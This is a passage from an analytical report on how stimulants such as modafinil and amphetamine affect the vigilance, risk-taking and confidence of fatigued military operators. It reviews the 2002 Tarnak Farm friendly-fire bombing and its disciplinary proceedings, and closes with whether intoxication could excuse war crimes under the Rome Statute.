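Van Cutsem and colleagues tested modafinil on 11 Belgian military student pilots. Each student stayed awake at home on two nights, taking two 200-milligram doses of modafinil on one night and a placebo on the other. At four in the morning, the students averaged 12 lapses on placebo and three on modafinil. On placebo, 67% of their responses fell within the target range of 200 to 400 milliseconds, compared with 87% on modafinil. The researchers had told them that both treatments might improve performance, but all 11 correctly guessed which night they had taken modafinil, so expectation may have contributed to the difference.

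In many of the older trials, people took a drug after more than 40 hours awake, which is longer than most night missions require. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested people after a more realistic time awake. They gave 32 Dutch air force volunteers 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo, on separate days, after a median of 17 hours awake. Van Cutsem and colleagues note that the effects in that trial were strongest four to six hours after the dose. An operator who waits to feel sleepy before taking modafinil may therefore spend part of the shift without its full benefit.

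One newer trial found that memory after sleep loss was better on modafinil than at the rested baseline. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept 14 healthy men awake for 36 hours on two occasions, and gave them 400 milligrams of caffeine on one and 400 milligrams of modafinil on the other. The men watched a series of shapes and judged whether each matched the one shown two steps earlier. Their accuracy stayed at its rested level with caffeine and rose above that level with modafinil. But the men always took the rested test first, so practice could have improved their later scores, and the trial had no placebo condition to show how far they would have declined without a drug. The doses were also not equivalent, since in earlier trials it took about 600 milligrams of caffeine to match modafinil.

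### Planning and the quality of effort

Targeting often requires people to plan several steps and abandon a first impression when new evidence arrives. In *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation*, Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers a stimulant or a placebo after 44 hours awake, then tested these abilities. In the Tower of London, a puzzle that people try to solve in as few moves as possible, volunteers on modafinil or dextroamphetamine needed fewer moves than those on placebo. Those on modafinil also deliberated longer before moving. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, the modafinil group was the least likely to persist with the old rule. This is encouraging for an operator who has to recognize that what looked like a rifle is a hoe.

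In the 2005 experiment, caffeine and modafinil improved performance on some of the more complex tasks, but dextroamphetamine appeared to worsen performance on others. Each group had only 12 people, and the researchers were unsure whether the drugs really differed in their effects on these tasks.

Bowman and colleagues studied a harder kind of problem in 40 people who were not deprived of sleep. Participants had to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable combination of items without exceeding a weight limit. Picking the items with the best ratio of value to weight solves the easy versions, but the harder ones require taking some of those items out again. In separate sessions, each person took 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil, 30 milligrams of methylphenidate (Ritalin) and a placebo. They worked on eight problems twice in each session, with up to four minutes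 per attempt.

People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But on the drugs, their knapsacks were worth slightly less. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer on each problem and made about seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. All three drugs reduced the average value gained per move by about as much as making the problem one and a half points harder on a scale from zero to four.

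The decline seems to come from less systematic thinking. When people had taken a drug, their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, and they then moved more items around trying to improve it. People who performed above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while below-average performers tended to rise. This should worry an air force that selects pilots for ability, because those pilots may be the ones the drugs harm most. But Bowman and colleagues tested rested people. An exhausted pilot has already lost some ability, so the same drug could help an exhausted pilot even if it would harm a rested one.

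### Impulse control

There is less good evidence on impulse control. Bowman and colleagues included a stop-signal task in their battery of simpler tests, but a person's scores on that battery did not predict how the drugs would affect their knapsack performance. It is therefore risky to infer from a simple laboratory test how a stimulant will affect the way someone makes a complicated decision.

Amphetamine can make people less impulsive, which is partly why doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues list restlessness, euphoria and tunnel vision among its dose-dependent side effects, all of which could make a pilot act too soon. They also report that nobody has proved the drug causes serious problems in operational personnel. This is less reassuring than a trial would be, because when a pilot makes a bad decision on amphetamine after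 20 hours awake, investigators can't tell whether the drug or the fatigue caused it.

### Risk

*Restoration of risk-propensity during sleep deprivation* (2008) reports a US experiment on risk-taking in 54 adults after 44 hours awake. Volunteers took 600 milligrams of caffeine, 20 of dextroamphetamine, 400 of modafinil or a placebo, and repeated the risk tests two hours later. People on placebo were more cautious than when rested, and their risk-taking on the balloon task fell by 32%. People on dextroamphetamine took risks at about their rested level. On several measures they took significantly more risks than people on placebo or caffeine, but not significantly more than people on modafinil. With only 12 people in the modafinil group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two drugs.

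One can describe this result as amphetamine increasing risk-taking or as amphetamine restoring a normal attitude to risk, depending on whether one compares people on the drug with equally tired people on placebo or with their rested selves.

However, a normal willingness to take risks does not guarantee good choices. In *Gambling when sleep deprived* (2012), 54 volunteers played the Iowa Gambling Task when rested, after 23 and 46 hours awake, and again after a night's sleep. After hour 44, each took caffeine, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in the same doses as in the balloon experiment. All three drugs reduced sleepiness and improved vigilance, but decisions on the gambling task stayed as poor as on placebo until people had slept. The matching numbers, doses and timing suggest that the two papers may describe the same volunteers, so they should not count as independent evidence.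 If they do describe the same volunteers, the combined results are troubling, because people regained their appetite for risk without regaining their ability to learn which risks to avoid.

The effect of sleep loss on risk-taking is less settled than the balloon result suggests. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies associated sleep loss with riskier decisions. Duration may explain part of the disagreement. In *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation*, William Killgore, then an army researcher, also gave the balloon task to 25 adults over 75 hours awake. He suggested to Neurology Reviews, in *Caffeine intake prevents risk taking* (2009), that after several nights people may reach a "breaking point" and suddenly lose much of their control over their behavior. Caffeine seemed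 to protect against this. A stimulant might therefore increase risk-taking on the second night but reduce it on the third.

### Confidence

In the example of four operators, amphetamine made people surer of their first impressions. The most direct experiment on this question suggests that modafinil is more likely to have that effect. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake for 64 hours and gave each of them 300 milligrams of modafinil, 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine or a placebo. The volunteers made visual judgments, did difficult mental addition and assessed their own performance.

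People on placebo got worse at the tasks but still judged their own performance well. Those on amphetamine also judged themselves accurately throughout. People on modafinil consistently overestimated their performance, most of all two to four hours after a dose. The doses and hours match those of the 1995 experiment with 41 volunteers. If the two papers describe the same people, about 14 took each drug, which is a small sample for a general claim about either.

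The placebo result means that an exhausted operator may know their judgment is impaired. Someone who knows this can look again, ask a colleague or refuse to approve the strike. An operator on modafinil might identify the figure beside the truck more accurately, but be less inclined to check when they are wrong.

Later work has only partly supported the finding. In *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004) gave about 300 milligrams to 18 rested adults. Their confidence in individual answers matched their accuracy well. They tended to overrate their performance on whole tasks, but not to a statistically significant degree. Jialin Li and colleagues found that modafinil improved people's handling of conflicting information without changing how well they thought they had done. Li told PsyPost, in *Neuroscience study indicates the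 narcolepsy drug modafinil enhances cognitive control*, that the drug therefore does not simply promote self-confidence. Modafinil may cause overconfidence mainly in people who are short of sleep, which is the group air forces give it to.

Van Cutsem and colleagues looked for overconfidence in the Belgian student pilots. On the placebo night, students who rated their own performance higher tended to react faster. The correlation between ratings and reaction times was weak for ratings made before the test (−0.35) and moderate for those made afterwards (−0.47). On the modafinil night, the students' ratings had no significant relationship with their reaction times. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the students overestimated themselves.

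The data do not establish that interpretation. A missing correlation means that ratings did not track performance, but not that they were too high. The students rated their performance higher on modafinil, and it was better. Van Cutsem and colleagues also point out that performance varied much less on the modafinil night, which would weaken a correlation even if people's self-knowledge had not changed. People have more difficulty ranking their own performances when they are nearly all the same.

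Seven of the 11 students said at least once on the placebo night that they would be unsafe to fly, compared with four on modafinil. The change was justified if modafinil made them safer pilots, but the experiment did not include a flying test.

The evidence on how amphetamine affects confidence is mixed. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues list increased self-confidence as a possible side effect, while Baranski and Pigeau found that people given 20 milligrams assessed their own performance well. These findings are compatible if amphetamine makes people feel more capable in general without distorting how they rate a task they have just done. A targeting decision involves both kinds of confidence, and no experiment described here measured them together.

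### Differences between people

Averages conceal large differences in how people respond to the same pill. For each student pilot, Van Cutsem and colleagues subtracted the reaction time on modafinil from the reaction time on placebo at ten points during the trial. They then calculated what share of the variation in these benefits came from differences between people, and not from changes within the same person:

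variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation within people) = 1,720 ÷ (1,720 + 189) = 0.90

A result of 0.90 means that students who gained most at one time of night generally gained most at other times too. The same calculation for sleepiness gave only 0.19, so how much more awake a student felt was a poor guide to how much modafinil improved their reactions.

The researchers call the differences in reaction time stable, but each student had only one night on modafinil and one on placebo. A student who had an unusually bad placebo night would appear to benefit from the drug at every point of the comparison. Researchers would have to repeat both nights to show that the difference comes from the person, and Van Cutsem and colleagues recommend doing so in future work. Earlier research they cite does support lasting individual differences, and one follow-up of Dutch aircrew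 found that the people most vulnerable to fatigue gained most from modafinil.

Genetic tests cannot yet replace trying the drug in advance. Van Cutsem and colleagues tested four students for a gene that affects how the brain breaks down dopamine. The two with the variant expected to predict a smaller benefit had a larger one. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers advise against genetic profiling for now. They recommend a baseline test of each person. This test should record overconfidence as well as reaction time. Otherwise, a squadron might clear a pilot who reacts quickly on modafinil but can no longer tell good decisions from bad.

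### Time perception

A pilot who misjudges how much time has passed may attack when he would otherwise have waited, for example because he thinks a threat has lasted a minute or that he has no time left to ask for clearance. This is relevant to the claim that amphetamine distorted the perception of Harry Schmidt, the American pilot who bombed Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan in 2002.

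Researchers test time perception by asking people to estimate the length of an interval, produce one of a given length, or reproduce one they have just experienced. Reaction time does not measure this ability, because a person can respond to a light in 330 milliseconds and still be badly wrong about how long ago it appeared.

Amphetamine could plausibly affect these judgments by speeding up the operator's sense of time. On one influential theory, the brain times intervals by counting pulses from an internal clock, and dopamine makes the clock run faster. Animals on stimulants have often responded too early in timing experiments, as though more time had passed. Findings in humans are less consistent and depend on the length of the interval and how much attention people pay to it. If an operator's clock ran 10% fast, a 40-second window would seem to be over after about 36 seconds, and the operator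 might miss the chance for a last look at the figure beside the truck.

The size of that error is hypothetical. The main stimulant trials on tired people mainly tested vigilance, planning, risk and confidence, and were not designed to measure how people judge elapsed time under threat. Fatigue and fear can also distort a pilot's sense of time, so a misjudgment would not by itself show what amphetamine had contributed. A visible countdown would reduce the problem for an operator at a console, but would help less in a cockpit, where the pilot has to judge how quickly an unexpected threat is developing.

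### Tired or rested: the choice of comparison

Whether a stimulant improves judgment depends on whom one compares the drugged person with. In the Belgian trial, about 90% of the students' responses were within the target range on the morning before each sleepless night. At four the next morning, the figure was 67% on placebo and 87% on modafinil. Modafinil made up for most, but not all, of the decline from sleep loss. Other abilities followed a different pattern.

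| Ability and drug | Compared with a tired person on placebo | Compared with a rested person |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance on modafinil (Van Cutsem and colleagues) | Much better | Slightly worse |
| Choices in the gambling task on caffeine, dextroamphetamine or modafinil | No better | Worse |
| Risk-taking in the balloon task on dextroamphetamine | More | About the same |
| Self-assessment on dextroamphetamine (Baranski and Pigeau) | Similar | Probably similar |
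| Self-assessment on modafinil (Baranski and Pigeau) | Less accurate | Probably less accurate |

Comparing a drugged operator with a tired, undrugged one is fair only when the military could not have provided a rested operator. Even then, caffeine is another possible comparison besides placebo. Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge that it is almost always available, and it matched the prescription drugs for vigilance in the 2005 experiment.

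A commander planning tomorrow's mission may also be able to give the crew time for a nap. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) found in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* that a short sleep restores some of the lost ability to make decisions. Because performance on the gambling task returned to normal only after sleep, a nap might protect the parts of judgment that a stimulant leaves impaired.

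If an air force gave the drugs to rested crews to make them perform better than normal, a third comparison would apply, with the same rested person without the drug. The evidence for this use is weak. In trials of single doses in rested adults, modafinil's average benefit is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and Bowman and colleagues found that solutions to hard problems got worse.

None of these comparisons shows that an operator is good enough. At four in the morning, the students on modafinil missed or responded late to about three of every hundred signals, far fewer than 12. Whether three is acceptable depends on what the signals represent. It may be fine for someone monitoring fuel levels, but not for someone with one chance to notice a child.

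### From the laboratory to a targeting decision

Vigilance tests are the most directly relevant to targeting. A drone operator may watch an almost unchanging picture for hours, and a lapse of attention makes the operator miss what is there, just as it does for a person taking the test. For vigilance, the experiments support giving an exhausted operator stimulants over leaving the operator untreated.

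The tests of risk are harder to apply to targeting decisions. In the balloon task, people lose their own winnings if the balloon bursts, whereas an operator who fires on a misidentified target harms civilians. It is also unclear which choice is riskier, since firing may endanger bystanders and holding fire may endanger soldiers. A drug that restored an operator's appetite for risk could therefore make them more or less likely to fire, and we can't tell which from the balloon task.

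The gambling and knapsack tasks have a similar limitation. Card players learn from frequent wins and losses, but an operator may not discover for weeks whether a strike killed civilians. A knapsack problem has a best answer that a computer can find, but a judgment of proportionality does not. Poor performance on these tasks is a reason to suspect that someone would judge proportionality badly, but it does not measure how badly.

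In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) gave special forces soldiers repeated 200-milligram doses of caffeine over three nights of wakefulness and included live-fire shooting among the tests. Marksmanship tests measure whether soldiers can hit a target, but not whether they can judge when not to shoot, which is the central question here. Direct evidence on moral judgment is even scarcer. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night, but notes that few studies have examined ethical decisions.

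Van Cutsem and colleagues suggest using war-game simulations to test whether overconfidence on modafinil matters in practice. A useful version would give the same operators ambiguous strike decisions when rested and when tired, with and without each drug, and record how sure they were of each decision and how often they asked for another look. If people on modafinil made fewer errors but stopped checking for the ones that remained, the drug would look successful on a test of vigilance alone.

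## What did the Tarnak Farm case decide about go pills?

In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, and killed four of them. His lawyers later said that amphetamine the Air Force gave him had affected his judgment. The Air Force punished him, but no court ruled on the drug argument, and the published findings of two inquiries did not address it.

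### The night of 17 April 2002

Two F-16s of the Illinois Air National Guard took off at 15:20 GMT to patrol northeastern Afghanistan, in case troops on the ground needed air support. Major William Umbach led, and Schmidt flew as his wingman. Accounts usually put the whole mission at about ten hours. By about 21:00 GMT, or 1:30 a.m. local time, the pilots had left their patrol area and were flying toward Kandahar to meet a tanker aircraft.

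A Canadian infantry company had been firing live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training site, since 16:01. One section was moving up a drainage ditch and shooting at targets with several weapons, including a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon. The *Chronology of Events* (2002) from Canada's official Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry records what happened next, with times given almost to the second. The controller in the table was aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft.

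| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21:21 | The pilots see fire on the ground and report it |
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his 20-millimeter cannon |
| 21:23:42 | The controller tells the pilots to "standby" |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly |
| 21:24:50 | The Canadians fire their last anti-tank round |
| 21:25:00 | The controller tells the pilots to "hold fire" and asks for details |
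| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports men on a road and artillery firing, and declares self-defense |
| 21:25:17 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to check his weapon settings |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases a 500-pound laser-guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits the edge of the ditch |
| 21:26:11 | The controller orders the pilots to disengage because the troops are friendly |

The bomb killed Sergeant Marc Léger, Corporal Ainsworth Dyer, Private Richard Green and Private Nathan Smith, and wounded eight others. When the controller asked where it had landed, Schmidt gave a position five or six nautical miles from the range. He then told Umbach he hoped he had done the right thing, and Umbach agreed.

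People later disputed what Umbach's reminder meant. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Visual Timeline Chart* (2002) records it as "lets make sure that it's not friendlies that's all". The Air Force treated this as a warning that Schmidt ignored. His lawyers called it a remark to nobody in particular and pointed out that the Air Force had also reprimanded Umbach for giving Schmidt "no direction".

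### The pills, the consent form and the pressure to take them

The US Air Force had been giving aircrew stimulants for about forty years. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* dates the practice to 1960 in Strategic Air Command, which flew long-range bombers, and to 1962 in Tactical Air Command, which flew fighters. The Los Angeles Times' *USAF OKs Uppers, Downers for Pilots* reports that in 1988 the Air Force confirmed it allowed stimulants on long flights but barred them in routine training. *Air Force May Have A Bitter Pill To Swallow*, a newspaper article reposted by the Media Awareness Project, says the Navy banned them for part of the 1990s and lifted the ban in 1999. A Navy officer interviewed for the article questioned whether anyone would want to land on an aircraft carrier at night on amphetamines.

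For decades nobody formally collected data on go pills. After the 1991 Gulf War, Tactical Air Command surveyed its fighter pilots anonymously, and 464 replied, about 43% of those asked. Of those who replied, 57% had used go pills during the fighting, and 61% of the users considered them essential to the mission. Use ranged from 3% of pilots in one unit to 96% in another. According to the survey, the riskiest times were on the tanker and on the way home after a strike. Schmidt and Umbach were at a similar point in their own mission.

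The survey reported no adverse side effects, although pilots suspected that the pills had caused one case of nausea, two of jitteriness and one of spatial disorientation. This is reassuring about the effects pilots notice, but a questionnaire could not have identified a pilot whose judgment had changed without his knowing it. More than half of the pilots also did not reply.

The Air Force explained its policy publicly in January 2003, the same week a hearing opened on the charges against the two pilots. *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), an article from the service's press office, described the go pill as 5 or 10 milligrams of Dexedrine, a brand of dextroamphetamine whose stimulating effect lasts about four hours. It was a last resort after diet, exercise and planned sleep. Pilots had to try the drug on the ground first, and a doctor noted the results in their medical records.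 To show the need for the program, Elliott cited 391 Air Force accidents between 1991 and 2002 in which fatigue had played a part.

Only fighter and bomber crews could have the pills, because commanders could put extra pilots aboard tankers and transports. An F-16 on a combat patrol usually has one seat, so the pill was partly a substitute for a second pilot. The alternative was a shorter mission or a different aircraft.

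Sources disagree on whether pilots could really refuse go pills. Colonel Tom Hyde, whom Elliott interviewed, said it was advisable to take the pills along, but that "it's up to you whether or not to use it". Schmidt's lawyers wrote in their *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment* (Gittins, Moushon and Key, 2004) that Air Combat Command, the headquarters responsible for the fighter force, had directed crews on these missions to take amphetamine, and that Schmidt was "ordered" to use it. Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002), which relayed an article in the Independent, reported that pilots kept the pills in the cockpit and regulated their own doses, but could be barred from a mission if they refused them.

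These accounts can both be true. A pilot may be free not to take a pill during a mission over Afghanistan and still know that his commander could ground him for refusing.

In the appeal, the lawyers also argued that the consent form was defective because it failed to warn pilots against taking the drug while operating vehicles or doing anything hazardous. Umbach's lawyer, David Beck, made a similar argument at the 2003 hearing. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*, Beck said the manufacturers acknowledged effects on performance and judgment. The Air Force replied that it had tested the pills thoroughly and that their use was voluntary.

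A general warning about hazardous activity would have helped pilots little, because combat flying is hazardous by definition and the form existed to authorize the drug for it. They needed to know which errors to look out for.

The lawyers' broadest complaint was about the schedule. They wrote that Colonel David Nichols, who commanded the pilots' air group, had told General Hal Hornburg of Air Combat Command that the missions broke the limits on how long a lone pilot may be on duty, and that Hornburg neither changed the missions nor investigated whether a waiver was appropriate. They also alleged that the Air Force flew such long missions to avoid leaving the work to Navy carriers. These are advocates' claims, but the Air Force itself considered the flights unusual enough to study. *Fatigue and Use of Go/Nogo Pills in F-16 Pilots* (2004) covers exceptionally long combat missions from December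 2001 to June 2002, a period that includes the night of the bombing.

### The policy since then

Pilots continued to use go pills after the bombing. Air Force officers in Europe told Stars and Stripes that pilots almost never took them on routine flights and mostly used them on long flights to and from deployments. In the Iraq war of 2003, B-2 bomber pilots had them for missions that averaged almost 17 hours from one airfield and more than 35 from another. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004), an analysis of 94 of those sorties, attributed the controversy over stimulants partly to a lack of combat data.

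The rules today resemble those of 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) lists dextroamphetamine as authorized in all US military services and modafinil as authorized in the Air Force. A flight surgeon, a doctor who specializes in aviation medicine, may prescribe stimulants only after a unit commander authorizes them. The surgeon issues limited quantities, monitors the pilots and collects unused pills. Use is voluntary in every service, and the regulations prioritize rest and duty-hour limits.

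The researchers found no policy covering the whole Defense Department, so each service decides which aviators may take the pills and when. They suggested that Congress ask whether a common policy would improve safety. Civilian rules on stimulants are stricter. The Federal Aviation Administration does not let commercial pilots take them, although its medical examiners may approve occasional use of some sleeping pills.

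### From manslaughter charges to a fine

The Air Force charged both pilots on 11 September 2002 with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty. Together the charges carried up to 64 years in prison. In January 2003 a preliminary hearing, known as an Article 32 hearing, opened at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. It is comparable to a grand jury and helps a commander decide whether to hold a court-martial. Beck blamed the go pills on the opening day, and the two defense teams argued that nobody had told the pilots about the Canadian exercise.

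Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, commander of the 8th Air Force, decided on 19 June 2003 not to send either pilot to trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *General Carlson's Decisions in Tarnak Farms Cases* (2003). He reprimanded Umbach for "leadership failures" and supported his request to retire. He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 of the military's legal code, a procedure in which a commander hears the case and sets a limited penalty.

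Schmidt refused the offer on 25 June and demanded a court-martial. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial* records that Carlson then sent only the dereliction charge to trial, not the manslaughter or assault charges. Schmidt was accused of willfully failing to exercise flight discipline and to follow the applicable rules and special instructions. At this point a military judge might still have heard evidence about amphetamine.

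The case stalled because Schmidt wanted to discuss classified information with his civilian lawyer, Charles Gittins, who had no security clearance. The judge had set the trial for 5 April 2004, but a higher court halted the proceedings, according to the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals' *Schmidt v. Boone* (2004). The higher court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, ruled in Schmidt's favor on 7 June. It decided in *United States v. Schmidt* (2004) that he could discuss what he already knew with a cleared lawyer without first asking permission through the prosecution. The court did not consider the pills, and returned the case to the trial judge.

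Sixteen days later, Schmidt asked to go back to the Article 15 procedure, and Carlson agreed the same day. The Air Force described this as Schmidt's request, but his lawyers said that Carlson's staff had repeatedly approached them and that the two sides had negotiated for a month. Schmidt appeared before Carlson for one hour on 1 July. He gave his own account and submitted written material, but brought no witnesses.

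Carlson found Schmidt guilty. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* quotes the reprimand, in which Carlson accused Schmidt of "arrogance and a lack of flight discipline" and of using self-defense as a pretext. Carlson wrote that if Schmidt had felt threatened, he should have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance. Schmidt forfeited $5,672 in pay. He appealed on 15 July, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force general denies Schmidt appeal* (2004) reported on 3 August that the appeal had failed, which ended the proceedings.

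General Hornburg denied the appeal, which went to him under Article 15 as the next superior authority. The defense had already objected to him in the appeal, arguing that he was ultimately responsible for the order to take amphetamine and had ignored the warning about duty hours. He was the last person to consider whether the drug had contributed to the bombing.

### What the defense said the drug did

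The lawyers' expert, Dr. Lipman, gave evidence that amphetamine had affected Schmidt's judgment, making him misperceive how long the firing on the ground had lasted and act more quickly than he would have without the drug. This was a narrower claim than that amphetamine makes pilots reckless. The appeal summarizes Lipman's evidence in a single sentence and does not include the reasoning behind it.

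It is unclear how much of this reached Carlson. After the punishment, Fox News reported that Colonel Richard Harding, an Air Force lawyer, had said Gittins presented no evidence about the pills at the July hearing. The appeal, written nine days after Carlson announced his decision, lists amphetamine and night-vision goggles among the "contributing factors" that the lawyers had discussed in their written submission. These statements could both be accurate if Harding meant only the one-hour session, or if he did not consider a lawyer's written argument to be evidence. The appeal says the defense had "showed" the drug's effects with Lipman's evidence, but does not say when.

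The first part of the claim can be roughly checked because the inquiry timed the firing. The pilots saw ground fire from about 21:21, and the last anti-tank round left its launcher nearly four minutes later, at 21:24:50. If Schmidt had estimated the length of the firing that night, his figure could be compared with the record, but the appeal gives no estimate. A fast internal clock would have made the firing seem longer by an unknown amount, and perhaps more like a sustained attack.

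Captain Joseph Jasper, a Canadian officer on the range, testified that his soldiers had not fired for several minutes before the bomb hit. According to the inquiry's timeline, the last anti-tank round was fired 71 seconds before impact. Jasper may have been thinking of other weapons or another part of the range. But if he was wrong, he made the kind of mistake that Lipman attributed to Schmidt's use of amphetamine, and nobody suggested that Jasper had taken the drug.

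The second part, that Schmidt acted sooner than he otherwise would have, depends on what he would have done without the pill, and a rested Schmidt might have acted differently from an equally tired one. It also depends on the dose and when he took it, which the appeal does not give. The bomb fell six hours after takeoff, so by the Air Force's account the effect of a pill taken at the start would have worn off, although much of the drug would still have been in his blood. A pill taken on the way to the tanker might still have been having an effect.

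The defense also argued that Schmidt's decision was reasonable. An Air Force officer whom Carlson had assigned to help the defense concluded that any pilot unaware of the exercise could reasonably have acted in self-defense. This is hard to reconcile with the drug argument. If a sober pilot would also have dropped the bomb, amphetamine made no difference to the outcome, and if only a drugged pilot would have dropped it, the decision looks less reasonable. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and perhaps Schmidt's had to, but doing so meant that the drug was never the center of the defense.

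It is also unclear which decision the drug is supposed to have affected. According to the appeal, Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who led the American side of the investigation, testified that Schmidt acted reasonably when he released the bomb, and that the mistake was being in the area at all. If so, the important choices were the earlier ones, to turn toward the fire and descend when he could have flown away. An expert on amphetamine would have had to explain Schmidt's decisions during those four minutes as well as the last 35 seconds.

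### What the two inquiries found

A joint board led by an American and a Canadian general announced its conclusions in June 2002, and Canadian authorities released a summary of their own inquiry's findings at the same time. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that the joint board attributed the bombing to the two pilots' failure to exercise flight discipline, which led them to break the rules of engagement. The board considered failings in their immediate command contributing factors, not causes. The American general who presented these findings declined to discuss the details.

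The separate Canadian inquiry, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002), also held the pilots primarily responsible. It cleared the soldiers of any blame and noted that their weapons posed no threat to aircraft at the height the F-16s were flying. It had medical advisers, so it was equipped to consider fatigue and drugs. Its full report was published on 13 September 2002 (Department of National Defence, *Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry Final Report Released*, 2002), two days after the Air Force brought charges.

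The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* (2002) concluded that Schmidt mistook a ground exercise for fire aimed at aircraft, and that expectation seemed to have played a significant part. He mistook a group of infantry for an anti-aircraft weapon, then took what the findings call "hasty, imprudent actions". He also failed to mark the target's position properly, so he could not send the coordinates that might have let the controllers match his report to the Canadian exercise.

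The Board also criticized the organization around him. His squadron's planning process had unnecessarily filtered out information about the airspace, and neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew that the range existed. The Board thought that knowing this might have prevented the bombing.

The published versions of the Board's executive summary and these findings do not mention amphetamine or fatigue, and neither does Kozaryn's report of the joint board's conclusions. However, censors removed passages from the Canadian documents, and not mentioning a drug is different from finding that it did no harm. The Board and Lipman agreed that Schmidt acted too quickly, but Lipman attributed the haste to amphetamine, while the Board explained the error through expectation, poor technique and missing information. These causes could have worked together. If a pilot expects an ambush and has no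 other explanation for the flashes, even a slight effect from the drug may be enough to make him attack early.

### An argument that no court tested

The case set no precedent on go pills. The Air Force published no reasoning from Carlson on the subject, so his finding of guilt does not show that he rejected Lipman's evidence. Nor do the four deaths prove that amphetamine causes such errors. A court-martial could have heard Lipman under cross-examination, along with an opposing expert, but Schmidt gave up that opportunity when he returned to the Article 15 procedure. Whether a drug supplied by the military could ever excuse a crime is a separate legal question.

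Umbach is the closest comparison to Schmidt. He flew the same mission, saw the same fire and, according to his lawyer, had been issued the same pills, yet his first reaction was to urge caution. This counts against any claim that the drug alone made an attack likely. The drug may still have affected Schmidt's decision, since people respond very differently to the same stimulant, and Umbach did help with the weapon settings after Schmidt declared self-defense.

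The case is troubling for human control whatever the drug did, because the attack would have passed an ordinary checklist for keeping a human in the loop. Schmidt chose the target and released the bomb himself. A controller was supervising him and twice told him to wait, and he had 35 seconds after declaring self-defense in which he could have stopped. But he didn't know that friendly troops were training below him, and he lacked the patience to find out.

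Responsibility is harder to place. Tracing it back as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose would lead to the planners who left the range out of the information they gave the pilots and, if the defense was right about the duty hours, to the generals who scheduled the missions and supplied amphetamine to make them possible. The disciplinary proceedings dealt only with the two pilots. A serious investigation of the drug argument would have needed Schmidt's dose, the time he took it, his hours of sleep, and some record of how he made decisions with and without the drug. The Air Force already tested each pilot's reaction to the drug on the ground and kept the results, so part of that record may have existed before he took off.

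## Can a military-issued drug or device excuse a war crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows intoxication as a defense to war crimes only in extreme cases. An operator on the usual dose of a stimulant would almost never qualify. Many mistakes operators make on stimulants would not be war crimes anyway, because the operator did not know who or what they were attacking.

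### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Statute, prosecutors normally have to prove both intent and knowledge. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016) explain in *Soldier 2.0* that people have intent if they mean to perform the act and either mean to cause its result or are aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists, such as that the people beside a truck are civilians.

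Suppose an operator on amphetamine mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle and approves a strike, intending to kill a fighter. Prosecutors could not prove an intentional attack on a civilian, whether the mistake came from the drug, fatigue or poor light, so the operator would not need a special defense. The drug would matter mainly as evidence that the mistake was honest.

Other charges require less. A few of the ICC's crime definitions use the phrase "knew or should have known", and national prosecutors can charge people with careless killing, as the US Air Force did when it first charged Schmidt with involuntary manslaughter.

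Devices make it harder to establish what an operator knew. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner point out that an enhancement may sharpen or filter what someone perceives. If a headset removed a child from the operator's view as clutter, the operator did not know about the child. The US Army and DARPA have developed a system that detects the brain's unconscious reaction to a visual threat. A similar device might record a response to a child whom the operator never consciously noticed. Article 30 requires awareness, so the recording should not count as proof of knowledge.

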